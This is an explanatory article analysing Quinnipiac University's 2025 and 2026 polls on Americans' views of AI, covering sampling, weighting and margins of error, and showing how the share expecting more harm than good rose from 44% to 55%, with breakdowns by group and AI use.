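# The March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good

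## How Quinnipiac conducts its polls and how to read the figures

In March 2026, 55% of American adults expected artificial intelligence (AI) to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April 2025 the figure was 44%.

Both figures come from telephone interviews by a polling institute at Quinnipiac University, a private university in Connecticut. Marketing professor Paul Falcigno started the poll in 1988 as a class project covering only Connecticut. Doug Schwartz has directed it since 1994, and national surveys began in 2001, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *About* page. The university pays for the poll, and no candidate or outside organization commissions the questions, according to the poll's *Frequently Asked Questions*. However, the poll belongs to the university's Office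 of Marketing and Communications, which benefits from press coverage whatever the results. The university's schools of Computing & Engineering and Business worked on the AI surveys, and their professors supply the commentary in the press releases.

### From a phone number to a percentage

Quinnipiac finds respondents by random digit dialing. A computer generates phone numbers at random, so the sample can include people with unlisted numbers and adults who have never registered to vote. Some pollsters use voter lists instead, as Fox News (2026) did for a March poll on nearly the same dates, which therefore reached only registered voters.

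The fullest account of the procedure is the method statement for a May 2026 survey of 1,316 adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and the poll's *Methodology* page describes the calling routine. The company Dynata generates separate samples of landline and cell phone numbers, using area codes to spread each across the regions of the country. Interviewers dial the numbers by hand from 5 to 9 p.m. local time on weekdays, with further hours at weekends. They call back if nobody answers, and try each number at least three times. On a landline, the interviewer asks for the adult in the household whose birthday comes next. This selects an adult roughly at random, which keeps the sample from overrepresenting people who usually answer the phone. Landlines supplied only 132 of the 1,316 interviews in May 2026. Live interviewers read the questions in English or Spanish, using the wording that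 Quinnipiac later publishes.

The people who answer the phone and agree to talk don't match the makeup of the country, so Quinnipiac weights their answers, counting some more than others. Suppose adults without a college degree make up 60% of the population but only 50% of the people interviewed. Each of their answers then counts 1.2 times, and each graduate's counts 0.8 times. Quinnipiac uses census figures to adjust for region, gender, age, education and race. Its procedure, sample balancing, typically corrects one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all of them match the census figures. Quinnipiac also adjusts for whether people have a landline, a cell phone or both.

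In May 2026 Quinnipiac also matched the sample to the party identification in its own recent polls and to the 2024 presidential vote. It says only that it "may" do this in any given survey. Doing so in one AI survey but not another would have little effect on the headline figure. In March 2026, 52% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats expected more harm than good, so moving 5% of respondents from one party to the other would change the total by about a third of a percentage point.

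The effect of weighting is visible in the employment figures. Of the 1,397 people interviewed in March 2026, 800 had a job, which is 57%. The published table has 63%, presumably because the raw sample contained too many retired people. (The trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which set old and new results side by side, have 67% employed next to 37% not employed. That adds up to 104%, so the 67 must be a slip.)

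### The surveys

The oldest AI figure in those trend tables comes from a poll that Quinnipiac released on May 24, 2023. Quinnipiac asked employed adults how concerned they were that AI might make their jobs obsolete. This is the only AI question from 2023 in the tables, but Quinnipiac asked at least one other that year. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reported that, in response to that question, 54% of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help.

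The larger surveys began in April 2025 with the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). After the March 2026 survey, Quinnipiac ran one on higher education, reported in *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026). It returned to AI in general in September and published the results on September 30 in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, gives the dates and size of that last survey.

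| Interviews | Adults | Printed margin of error | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3–7, 2025 | 1,562 | ±2.5 points | AI in general |
| of whom employed | 867 | ±3.3 | Own job and AI at work |
| March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 | ±3.3 | AI in general, with many 2025 questions repeated |
| of whom employed | 800 | ±4.3 | Own job and AI at work |
| April 9–13, 2026 | 1,210 | ±3.5 | Higher education, including AI in colleges |
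| of whom with an associate's (usually two-year) degree or higher | 654 | ±4.8 | Whether the degree was worth it |
| September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 | ±3.5 | AI safety and AI companies, with the harm-or-good question again |

Quinnipiac draws new phone numbers for each survey. The results can therefore show that the population moved, but not which individuals changed their minds.

### What respondents heard

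In April 2025 and March 2026, interviewers began the AI questions by defining AI as technology that "enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do". They gave the examples of "creating text, images, and making decisions", then asked respondents how much they felt they knew about AI.

This broad definition covers both chatbots that draft emails and software that rejects loan applications, so two people who answer "more harm" may be thinking of very different things.

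The interviewer asks whether respondents expect AI to "do more good than harm" in day-to-day life, or the reverse. The question has no middle option, such as "about equal", and no time frame. Respondents who would not choose had to say so unprompted. Quinnipiac lists them as DK/NA, for "don't know" or "no answer", and counts them when calculating the percentages, so the 55% is a share of all adults, including the 11% who chose neither answer.

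Quinnipiac worded the question about whether AI would do more good or harm the same way in both years, but the questions before it differed. In 2026 interviewers had just asked how excited and how concerned people were about AI, while in 2025 the preceding AI questions were about knowledge, trust, impact and use.

Quinnipiac asked some questions of only part of the sample, so the percentages for those questions apply only to that group. In March 2026, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. Since 63% of adults were employed, that is about 19% of all adults.

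### Margin of error and design effect

A different sample of 1,397 people would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error measures how much difference to expect from chance alone. In 95 of 100 such samples, the true figure would fall within that margin of the poll's figure. In Quinnipiac's own example, if a candidate has 40% support in a survey with a 3-point margin of error, the true support is likely to be between 37% and 43%.

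The textbook formula assumes a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts once. For a share *p* among *n* respondents,

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

The margin of error is widest when 50% of respondents choose an answer, where it is 98/√*n* percentage points for *n* respondents. For 1,397 respondents, this formula gives 2.6 points, but Quinnipiac reported 3.3.

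The gap comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate compared with a simple random sample. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin of error, so the design effect here is (3.3/2.6)², or about 1.6. Weighting reduces precision because an answer that counts three times also adds three times as much random error as an answer that counts once. A common approximation of the design effect is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. The weights of 1.2 and 0.8 in the example above give only 1.04, so a design effect of 1.6 implies that Quinnipiac's real weights are far more uneven. The 1,397 interviews gave about the same precision as 880 interviews from a simple random sample.

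A design effect of 1.6 is not unusual. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published a design effect of 1.67 for an AI survey of 1,320 adults, with a margin of 3.48 points. The same arithmetic reproduces that margin to within about a hundredth of a point. For Quinnipiac's April and September 2026 surveys, it gives design effects of about 1.5.

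The April 2025 survey does not fit this pattern. Its printed margins of 2.5 points for all 1,562 respondents and 3.3 points for the 867 employed adults match the simple formula, so Quinnipiac left the design effect out that year. In 2026 it states that the margins include it. With a design effect of 1.6, the 2025 margin for all respondents would have been about 3.1 points, only slightly below the 3.3 of 2026. Comparing the printed margins therefore overstates how much more precise the 2025 survey was. This correction assumes that the weights were about as uneven in both years, which seems likely because the pollster and method were the same.

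### Comparing surveys, answers and groups

Both surveys contain chance error, so a change between them has a wider margin than either figure alone. The errors are independent and partly cancel, which is why the margins do not simply add up. The rule is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

√(3.3² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.5 points.

For figures near 50%, a change between April 2025 and March 2026 is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds about 4.5 percentage points. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%, an 11-point increase that is well above that threshold. The share who felt they knew "a good amount" about AI fell from 35% to 31%, a 4-point drop that could easily be due to chance.

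The margin of error is smaller for percentages near 0% or 100%. For an answer that 15% of the March sample gave, it is about 2.4 points instead of the published 3.3. The margin is larger for the gap between two answers to the same question, because a respondent who switches from "more good" to "more harm" lowers one figure and raises the other. It can reach nearly twice the published margin, and is about 6 points for the gap between the 55% and 34% in March 2026.

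Most mistakes in reading the poll are likely to come from the crosstabs, the tables that split each question by party, sex, education, generation and income. Quinnipiac doesn't publish the size of these groups or their margins of error, though according to the May 2026 statement it will supply the margins on request. The margins are bound to be wide. With a design effect of 1.6, a group of 200 respondents has a margin of nearly 9 points, and a change in such a group from one year to the next has to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant.

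Another pollster's margins of error are also larger for smaller groups. AP-NORC (2026), a joint polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 1,150 adults on the same five days in March as Quinnipiac. Its margin of error was 4.0 points for all adults, 6.7 for the 377 Republicans and 8.8 for the 239 independents and others. Fox News does not report results for any group with fewer than 100 respondents.

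The main tables of March 2026 have 16 groups. Even if opinion had not moved in any of them, a reader who checked each one against its proper margin should still expect nearly one to show what looks like a real change by chance. A jump in a single group is therefore weak evidence, and similar changes in several neighboring groups are stronger evidence. The definition of Gen Z also changed slightly, from adults born from 1997 to 2007 in the 2025 survey to those born from 1997 to 2008 in 2026.

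### Errors outside the margin

These calculations account only for chance, and polls can also be wrong for other reasons. The May 2026 survey excluded Alaska and Hawaii, and none of the surveys could include people without a phone. Question wording, question order and the presence of a live interviewer can also affect answers. For example, some people may hesitate to tell an interviewer that they use AI for companionship.

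Non-response is probably the most serious of these. Most people whom pollsters call do not take part, and weighting can correct for this only on traits that have been measured across the whole population. The census measures age and education but not how people feel about technology. If adults who distrust AI are more (or less) willing than others of the same age and education to answer a pollster's questions, the 55% is off by an amount that cannot be calculated with any formula on Quinnipiac's pages. The rise from 44% in 2025 is more reliable than the 55% itself, because Quinnipiac used the same method in both years, and a bias that stayed the same would have shifted both figures in the same direction by about the same amount.

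## April 2025: the survey that set the baseline

A Quinnipiac University poll in April 2025 found that 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 38% expected more good than harm and 18% had no opinion.

That lead was barely larger than chance could produce. In its method statement, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) reports a margin of error for the survey's registered voters of 2.6 points without the design effect and 3.4 with it. Applying the same ratio to all adults gives a margin of nearly 6 points for the gap between the two answers, just under the actual gap of 6.

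Respondents were much more hopeful about medical advances, where 59% expected more good and 24% more harm. They were more pessimistic about education, where 54% expected more harm. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about day-to-day life, with 36% and 35% expecting more good. But answers differed widely between frequent users of AI and everyone else, and between rich and poor households.

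### The divides by use and income

Quinnipiac asked how often people used AI tools, naming ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as examples. The table shows how people at each level of use answered the question about whether AI would do more harm or good in day-to-day life.

| Group | More good | More harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI very often (16% of adults) | 74% | 17% | 8% |
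| Sometimes (25%) | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Rarely (26%) | 28% | 56% | 15% |
| Never (33%) | 20% | 57% | 24% |
| Household income above $200,000 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 49% | 37% | 14% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 36% | 46% | 19% |
| Below $50,000 | 26% | 59% | 16% |

People who rarely used AI were almost as likely to expect harm from it as people who never used it, while regular users were much less likely to expect harm.

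The gap between very frequent users and people who never used AI was also narrower on subjects further from daily experience. Very frequent users were 54 points more likely than non-users to expect AI to do more good than harm in day-to-day life, but only 20 points more likely to expect this for medical advances. Half of non-users thought AI would do more good than harm in medicine.

Optimism rose with each income bracket. The richest bracket was probably small, but even if it had only 150 people, the 34-point gap between it and the poorest would be about three times the gap's margin of error.

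The two divides overlap, because richer people used AI more. In households earning more than $200,000, 35% used it very often and 14% never did. In those earning less than $50,000, 10% used it very often and 42% never did.

By a rough calculation, differences in AI use could explain 16 points of the 34-point income gap. If people who used AI equally often held the same views whatever their income, 50% of the richest group and 34% of the poorest would expect more good than harm. The real figures were 60% and 26%. The 16-point estimate is probably too high, because frequent users were richer and part of their optimism may come from their income. The kind of work people do may explain some of the rest, since 52% of white-collar workers expected more good, against 29% of blue-collar workers.

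### Why neither divide shows what causes what

The obvious reading of the use figures is that people like AI more once they know it. *In-class AI usage and university students' attitudes* draws on self-perception theory, the idea that people partly infer their opinions from their own behavior. Students who use AI in class may adjust their attitudes to match their behavior, and frequent use may also make the technology more familiar and less frightening.

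But people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. This is hard to rule out as an explanation because the harm-or-good question is about day-to-day life. Someone who has no use for a chatbot has a reason both to leave it alone and to expect little good from it.

*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) used an August 2024 survey of American adults to compare users and non-users of generative AI, meaning tools that produce text or images. With age, gender, race, education, income, region and political ideology held constant, users' odds of giving a more favorable answer were still about 1.7 times those of non-users, so income and education do not explain the whole difference. Because the survey recorded use and attitudes at the same time, the analysis cannot show whether using AI makes people more optimistic or whether optimistic people are more likely to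 use it.

Quinnipiac's figures for men and women suggest that people's expectations of AI depend on much more than whether they use it. In April 2025, 41% of men and 39% of women used AI at least sometimes, but 46% of men expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 30% of women.

Gallup (2025) counted people as frequent users if they had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week. These users had more favorable views than other people of AI's effect on medical treatment, but more negative views of its effect on the spread of misinformation.

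Income poses a different problem because it is correlated with education, occupation and job security, any of which could shape people's expectations. Quinnipiac's tables show one trait at a time, so they cannot separate these effects. Reverse causation is unlikely, since disliking AI would probably not make a household poor within a few years.

Interviewing the same people twice would show whether new users became more optimistic after they started using AI. A better test would give some randomly chosen people a reason to use AI and compare them with the rest. Quinnipiac did neither, and its March 2026 table for the harm-or-good question no longer breaks down the answers by how often people use AI.

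### AI that judges people

Quinnipiac also asked whether people would be comfortable with an AI tool doing four specific jobs. Most were not comfortable with three of them:

| Use of AI | Comfortable | Not comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Screening health insurance claims | 23% | 71% |
| Screening loan applications by banks | 27% | 67% |
| Screening job applications by companies | 30% | 64% |
| Helping police identify suspects, for example by facial recognition | 53% | 42% |

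Even among people who used AI very often, only 37% were comfortable with it screening insurance claims and 40% with it screening loan applications. They split almost evenly on job applications. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), based on a survey with Bentley University, had earlier reported that 85% of adults were concerned about the use of AI for hiring decisions.

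Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people may have viewed police use of AI more favorably because they see it as protecting society. In Triantoro's view, people resist AI when it decides something about them personally, such as whether they get a job or a loan.

Other polling partly fits this reading. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that in June 2025 half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It also found that majorities wanted AI to play no role in deeply personal matters, such as judging whether two people could fall in love, but many accepted at least a small role for it in searching for financial crimes.

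Another possible explanation is the wording. Quinnipiac asked about AI used to "screen" applications, which could mean anything from sorting them to rejecting them without human review. In the police question, AI would "assist", which implies that an officer still decides. Most respondents can also picture themselves applying for a job more easily than standing in a police lineup. The survey can't separate these explanations from Triantoro's, because the police question differed from the others in all these ways.

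Answers to the police question also differed by party, with 66% of Republicans comfortable compared with 45% of Democrats. Comfort varied little with income, ranging from 51% to 56%.

People agreed more about AI in politics, with 86% concerned about political leaders using it to distribute fake or misleading information, including 63% who were very concerned. The share who were very concerned was 77% among Democrats and 57% among Republicans. A Republican was president at the time, which may have affected which leaders people had in mind.

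The 86% is hard to interpret as a judgment of AI, because the question describes an abuse and few people would say that lying politicians do not concern them. Quinnipiac did not ask a matching question about political falsehoods made without AI, so there is no way to tell how much of the concern is about the technology.

### How the professors read the results

Three Quinnipiac professors commented on the survey in the press release. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist, said lower-income Americans tended to view AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit. Jaiswal thought people were drawing lines based on trust, their own experience and "who stands to gain or lose", rather than rejecting AI outright.

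The income figures are consistent with the divide, but Quinnipiac did not ask people why they expected harm. Fear of losing their own jobs does not seem to be the main reason, since 25% of workers in households with incomes below $50,000 were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, the same share as in households with incomes of $100,000 to $200,000.

Most adults worried that AI would weaken the youngest generation's ability to think for itself. Jaiswal linked this to a growing dependence on chatbots, "even addiction", though none of the survey's questions measured dependence.

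Triantoro was more interested in the workplace and described "a growing AI divide". Among workers, 55% of those with a four-year degree were learning new skills to use AI at work, compared with 27% of those without one. The gap is large, but a first survey cannot show that it was growing. Many people also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most workers felt safe in their own, a pattern Triantoro called the "Workforce Paradox".

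Brian O'Neill, also a computer scientist, welcomed one of the gloomier results. Three quarters of adults trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and O'Neill found this "reassuring", a sign of healthy skepticism in people who use AI for research. O'Neill worried more that 37% of adults had researched topics with tools that generate text and are not built to judge whether it is correct. (The contrast O'Neill drew with search engines was already somewhat dated. By then ChatGPT and Copilot could both search the web before answering.)

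O'Neill interprets low trust as good judgment about a fallible tool, which implies that the public need not trust AI more for things to go well. But the people who used AI most were the least skeptical. Of those who used it very often, 43% trusted it most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of those who never used it. Much of the distrust O'Neill praised therefore came from people who did not use AI for research at all.

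### What a reader could have expected next

In the spring of 2025, Quinnipiac's tables and the latest trends elsewhere gave reason to expect that opinion of AI would improve as more people used it.

In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. In the announcement by Bentley University and Gallup (2024), Gallup senior partner Stephanie Marken linked the drop to growing familiarity. In *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, Capstick (2025) also judged that sentiment "appears to be warming". The share of Americans who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 35% in 2022 to 39% in 2024.

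Gallup found that 31% of people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI saw more harm than good, the same share as among all adults. They were more likely than all adults to see more good (22% against 13%) and less likely to choose the middle answer.

Pew's figures had moved in the other direction. *Public Opinion*, a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, noted that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52%. It was still 50% in June 2025. Gallup's harm figure also stopped falling, staying at 31% in 2025 and returning to 39% in 2026, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

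Even if using AI did make people more optimistic, the effect over one year would have been small. If one adult in ten had moved from never using AI to using it sometimes, and had taken on the views of the people already in that group, the share expecting more good would have risen by 3 points. That is too small a change to distinguish from chance with two surveys of this size.

Gallup's surveys let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 56% chose that answer in 2024. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, so many of the people who picked a side in April 2025 probably held their view loosely. Another 18% had no opinion, which left room for a larger shift. Some of them would presumably make up their minds as AI became more familiar. If they divided like everyone else, the shares expecting harm and good would both rise by a few points, and the harm share would remain slightly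 larger.

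## March 2026: the rise from 44% to 55% and who changed their minds

By March 2026 fewer Americans were undecided about AI, as the 2025 results had suggested would happen, but the share expecting good from it had not grown. The question had not changed. "When it comes to your day-to-day life," interviewers asked, "do you think AI will do more good than harm", with "more harm than good" as the alternative. The trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) give these results:

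| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | +11 | ±4.5 |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | −4 | ±4.4 |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | −7 | ±3.2 |

The margins in the last column are not Quinnipiac's, but they follow from its published figures.

### Testing the change

The share of Americans expecting more harm than good rose 11 points, far more than the roughly 4.5-point difference that could be due to chance between these two surveys. The other two changes are smaller, so judging them requires a more exact margin of error.

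Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the standard formula for a change between two independent polls. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ among *n*₁ and *n*₂ respondents,

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator from a polling firm, allows for weighting by dividing the number of interviews by the design effect, here 1.6. The two surveys then count as about 980 and 880 interviews. For the share with no opinion, the formula gives

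1.96 × √( 0.18 × 0.82/980 + 0.11 × 0.89/880 ) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points, less than half the actual fall of 7. For the share expecting more harm, the result is again 4.5 points. If opinion had not moved at all, two polls like these would differ by 11 points only a few times in a million. The true rise was probably between 6.5 and 15.5 points.

This conclusion depends little on the assumed design effect. The 2025 margins of error Quinnipiac reported for registered voters imply a design effect of 1.7 instead of 1.6, which raises the threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6 points. An 11-point rise would fall within the threshold only if both surveys had design effects above 9, which is implausible for a poll of this kind.

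The 4-point fall in "more good" answers is within the 4.4-point margin of error for that change, so optimism about AI may have fallen a little or not at all. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 7 times in 100, and Langer Research notes that pollsters often call results in this range "slight" differences.

People who expected harm outnumbered people who expected good by 6 points in 2025 and by 21 points in 2026. That 15-point increase is larger than the margin of error for a change in the lead, which is about 8 points.

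The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%, an increase of 11 percentage points, or one quarter. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described this as "an 11% increase", which would have raised the share to only about 49%.

Even a result this far outside the margin of error could come from a quirk of one survey. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends waiting for other surveys to repeat a surprising result. The Quinnipiac University Poll found a similar figure, 53%, in September 2026.

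The change in question order is a more serious worry than chance. In 2026, people first answered a question about concern, which could push them toward "more harm". In 2025, interviewers instead read AI users a list of things they might have done with it, such as researching a topic or analyzing data, right before the question, which could push them toward "more good". In 2026 that list came much later in the interview. Both differences would exaggerate the rise, but the tables offer no way to measure by how much. Question order seems unlikely to account for all 11 points, but it could easily account for a few.

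### What happened to the undecided

The 2025 and 2026 polls surveyed separate samples, so they show only the net change in each group, not how any individual's view changed. The simplest explanation for the 11-point rise is that 7 points came from people who had no opinion in 2025 and 4 from people who had expected more good. But the totals would be the same if 7% of adults had moved from no opinion to "more good" and 11% from "more good" to "more harm". The shrinking of the undecided group could therefore account for anywhere from none to 7 of the 11 points.

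The rise cannot be explained by undecided people splitting the same way as those who already had an opinion. In 2025, 54% of people with an opinion expected more harm than good. Had the 7 points of newly decided people split the same way, the 2026 totals would have been about 48% harm and 41% good. Instead, the share expecting harm among people with an opinion rose 8 points to 62%, more than the margin of error of about 5 points. Either the newly decided leaned heavily toward harm or a good number of optimists changed sides, and I would not be surprised if both happened.

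The share with no opinion also fell on the matching question about education, from 15% to 9%. People may have thought more about AI by 2026, or interviewers may have pressed harder for an answer. The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI did not rise, at 45% compared with 47% the year before. Harder pressing would explain why fewer people gave no opinion, but it would not by itself explain why a larger share of those with an opinion expected harm.

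### The groups that turned

The tables that the Quinnipiac University Poll published in 2025 and 2026 break down answers to the question by mostly the same groups. The rows below run from the largest rise in expected harm to the smallest.

| Group | April 2025: good / harm | March 2026: good / harm | Rise in harm, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they know a great deal about AI | 58% / 31% | 40% / 54% | 23 |
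| Household income $100,000 to $200,000 | 49% / 37% | 37% / 55% | 18 |
| Four-year college degree | 48% / 36% | 40% / 51% | 15 |
| White-collar workers | 52% / 36% | 43% / 50% | 14 |
| Gen Z | 47% / 42% | 36% / 55% | 13 |
| Household income above $200,000 | 60% / 30% | 52% / 41% | 11 |
| No four-year degree | 32% / 48% | 31% / 58% | 10 |
| Say they know hardly anything about AI | 20% / 51% | 22% / 61% | 10 |
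| Household income $50,000 to $100,000 | 36% / 46% | 38% / 55% | 9 |
| Baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964) | 30% / 51% | 33% / 58% | 7 |
| Blue-collar workers | 29% / 54% | 32% / 59% | 5 |
| Household income below $50,000 | 26% / 59% | 26% / 60% | 1 |

In 2025, more people expected good than harm in each of the first six groups. By March 2026, households with incomes above $200,000 were the only group in Quinnipiac's table for this question where that was still true.

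In the first six groups in the table, the share expecting more good fell by between 8 and 18 points, so many of the new pessimists probably replaced optimists. In the other six, that share barely changed, and the rise in "more harm" came from a fall in "no opinion". Among people who said they knew hardly anything about AI, for example, the share with no opinion fell from 29% to 17%.

Quinnipiac's other tables allow rough estimates of the size of these groups. About 190 people in each survey said they knew a great deal about AI. In a group that size, a change has to exceed about 13 points to stand out from chance, and the share expecting harm rose 23 points. The 18-point rise in the $100,000 to $200,000 bracket would be large enough even if only 200 people in each survey were in that bracket. The rises among graduates and white-collar workers are also larger than chance would usually produce.

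The rises in the other two favorable groups are less certain. Gen Z's 13-point rise is close to the minimum for statistical significance in a group of about 200, and Pew Research Center says young people are less likely to respond to surveys, so surveys often interview fewer of them than their share of the population suggests. If the richest bracket had 150 people in each survey, its 11-point rise would fall short of the roughly 14 points needed for significance.

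The groups overlap heavily. A well-paid lawyer counts as a graduate, a white-collar worker and a member of a high-income household, so when such people change their minds, the shift shows up in three rows. The six favorable groups are therefore much weaker evidence than six separate surveys would be.

Some of the groups that were most favorable in 2025 probably looked that way partly by chance, so their figures would tend to move back toward the average in 2026 even if nobody changed their mind. This matters most for small groups with extreme results, such as self-described experts, 58% of whom expected more good than harm in 2025.

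Respondents also place themselves in that group. Someone who read a lot of alarming news about AI during the year may have become more pessimistic and also gone from saying they know "just some" to saying they know "a great deal". Education and generation are safer to compare across the year because few adults move between those categories in that time.

It is less certain that favorable groups moved *more* than the others. The rise was 15 points among graduates and 10 among everyone else, a difference that chance could easily produce. People without a degree are nearly two thirds of adults, so they supplied about half of the national rise. Income gives the best evidence of an uneven shift. If the lowest bracket and the $100,000 to $200,000 bracket each had about 300 people per survey, the 17-point difference between their changes would be slightly more than the 14 points that chance could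 plausibly produce.

Even this could partly reflect the question order. In 2025, interviewers skipped the list of AI activities for people who never used AI, and these people were most common in the poorest bracket. Richer people were more likely to have just heard the list, so removing it in 2026 would have affected their answers more.

### Party and sex

In March 2026, 52% of Republicans, 59% of Democrats and 58% of independents expected AI to do more harm than good. Independents had changed the most. In 2025 they were almost evenly split, with 42% expecting more good and 41% more harm. By 2026, only 32% expected more good.

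Each party group had around 400 people, judging by the party shares among registered voters in 2025, so a change needs to be about 8 or 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 17-point rise among independents is well above that, the 9-point rise among Democrats is borderline, and the 6-point rise among Republicans could be chance. The share of Republicans expecting more good than harm also rose slightly, from 36% to 39%, but that change means little on its own.

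The difference between the sexes is clearer. Among women, 61% expected more harm and 26% more good, compared with 49% and 42% among men. Men were among the groups that switched from expecting more good to expecting more harm. In 2025, 46% of them expected more good and 37% more harm.

Women became more pessimistic by almost the same amount as men, so men remained 16 points more likely than women to expect more good than harm. Several other gaps appeared to narrow. White-collar workers had been 23 points more likely than blue-collar workers to expect more good, but were 11 points more likely in 2026. The gap between Gen Z and baby boomers fell from 17 points to 3. Both changes could be due to chance, but they make it harder to describe pessimism about AI as mainly a view of older people or blue-collar workers.

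### Concern, excitement and surprise

In 2026, Quinnipiac added three questions about how people felt about AI. Eighty percent of adults were concerned, including 38% who were very concerned. Thirty-five percent were excited, including 6% who were very excited, and a third were not excited at all.

These questions were new, so the answers can't be compared with 2025, but they help to interpret the harm-or-good question. Since 80% were concerned and only 55% expected more harm than good, at least a quarter of adults were concerned about AI without expecting it to make their daily lives worse on balance. The 80% includes the 42% who chose "somewhat concerned", an answer people could easily give about almost any powerful technology.

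At least 15% of adults must also have been both concerned and excited, since only 18% said they were not concerned and 2% gave no answer. Pew's regular question asks whether people are more concerned or more excited, so it cannot show this overlap as directly.

People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned about it, but many were also excited. Half were very concerned and 44% were excited, compared with 31% and 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

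Excitement about AI varied with income much more than concern did. In households earning more than $200,000, 52% were excited, compared with 29% in those earning less than $50,000. The richest group was the only one that still expected AI to do more good than harm, yet 76% of them were concerned, about the same as the 79% in the poorest group.

The parties differed more in their concern about AI than in the harm they expected from it. Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned (49% against 28%), but only 7 points more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their own lives. The concern question was about AI in general, so people could answer it with elections, war or the economy in mind.

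About half of adults (51%) said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said slower. Women (56%) were more likely than men (45%) to say faster, but the share varied little between Gen Z, millennials, Gen X and baby boomers. The question did not cover whether people welcomed the speed. It also relied on people remembering what they had expected, and many probably never had a clear expectation.

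### No change in perceived impact

People reported that AI affected their lives about as much as it had a year earlier. In both surveys, 21% said it affected their day-to-day lives a lot. The share who said "some" fell from 32% to 29%, and the share who said "not at all" rose from 14% to 17%, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

The same was true in groups that had become much more pessimistic. Among graduates, 59% said in both years that AI affected their lives a lot or some, while the share expecting more harm than good rose from 36% to 51%. In households earning more than $200,000, the share reporting a lot or some impact was 66% in 2025 and 60% in 2026.

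This makes it less likely that expectations worsened because AI was interfering more with people's daily lives. The harm-or-good question is about the future, so someone can become more worried without noticing any difference at home or at work. Still, the impact question measures only how much AI affects people, not whether the effect is good or bad. A person who found AI helpful in 2025 and a nuisance in 2026 could have answered "some" both times.

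## March 2026: more use, no more trust

Americans felt no more affected by AI in March 2026 than a year earlier, but many more of them had used it. About half (51%) had used an AI tool to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37%. The trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll give these figures:

| Have used AI tools for | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points | Margin of error for the change |
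|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching topics | 37% | 51% | +14 | ±4.5 |
| Analyzing data | 17% | 27% | +10 | ±3.8 |
| Creating images | 16% | 24% | +8 | ±3.6 |
| School or work projects | 24% | 27% | +3 | ±4.0 |
| Writing something | not asked | 28% | | |
| Medical advice | not asked | 20% | | |
| Personal advice | not asked | 15% | | |
| Companionship | not asked | 5% | | |

The margins assume a design effect of 1.6, as before. The rises in research, data analysis and image creation are more than twice their margins, but the rise in school or work projects could be due to chance. Writing has no 2025 figure because Quinnipiac asked that year only about writing emails, which 18% had done with AI.

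The question covers anything people have ever done with AI, so someone who tried it once or has stopped using it counts as much as a daily user. Figures of this kind tend to rise even when regular use is flat.

Some of the 51% may not have set out to use AI at all. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the elections nonprofit States United, cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, but 60% read the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Quinnipiac left respondents to decide whether reading such a summary counts as using an AI tool.

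### Use by age and income

| Group | Research | Writing | Analyzing data | Images | Medical advice | Volunteered "never used" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 63% | 35% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 16% |
| Millennials | 52% | 33% | 34% | 33% | 22% | 21% |
| Gen X | 57% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 26% | 22% |
| Baby boomers | 41% | 16% | 14% | 9% | 15% | 39% |
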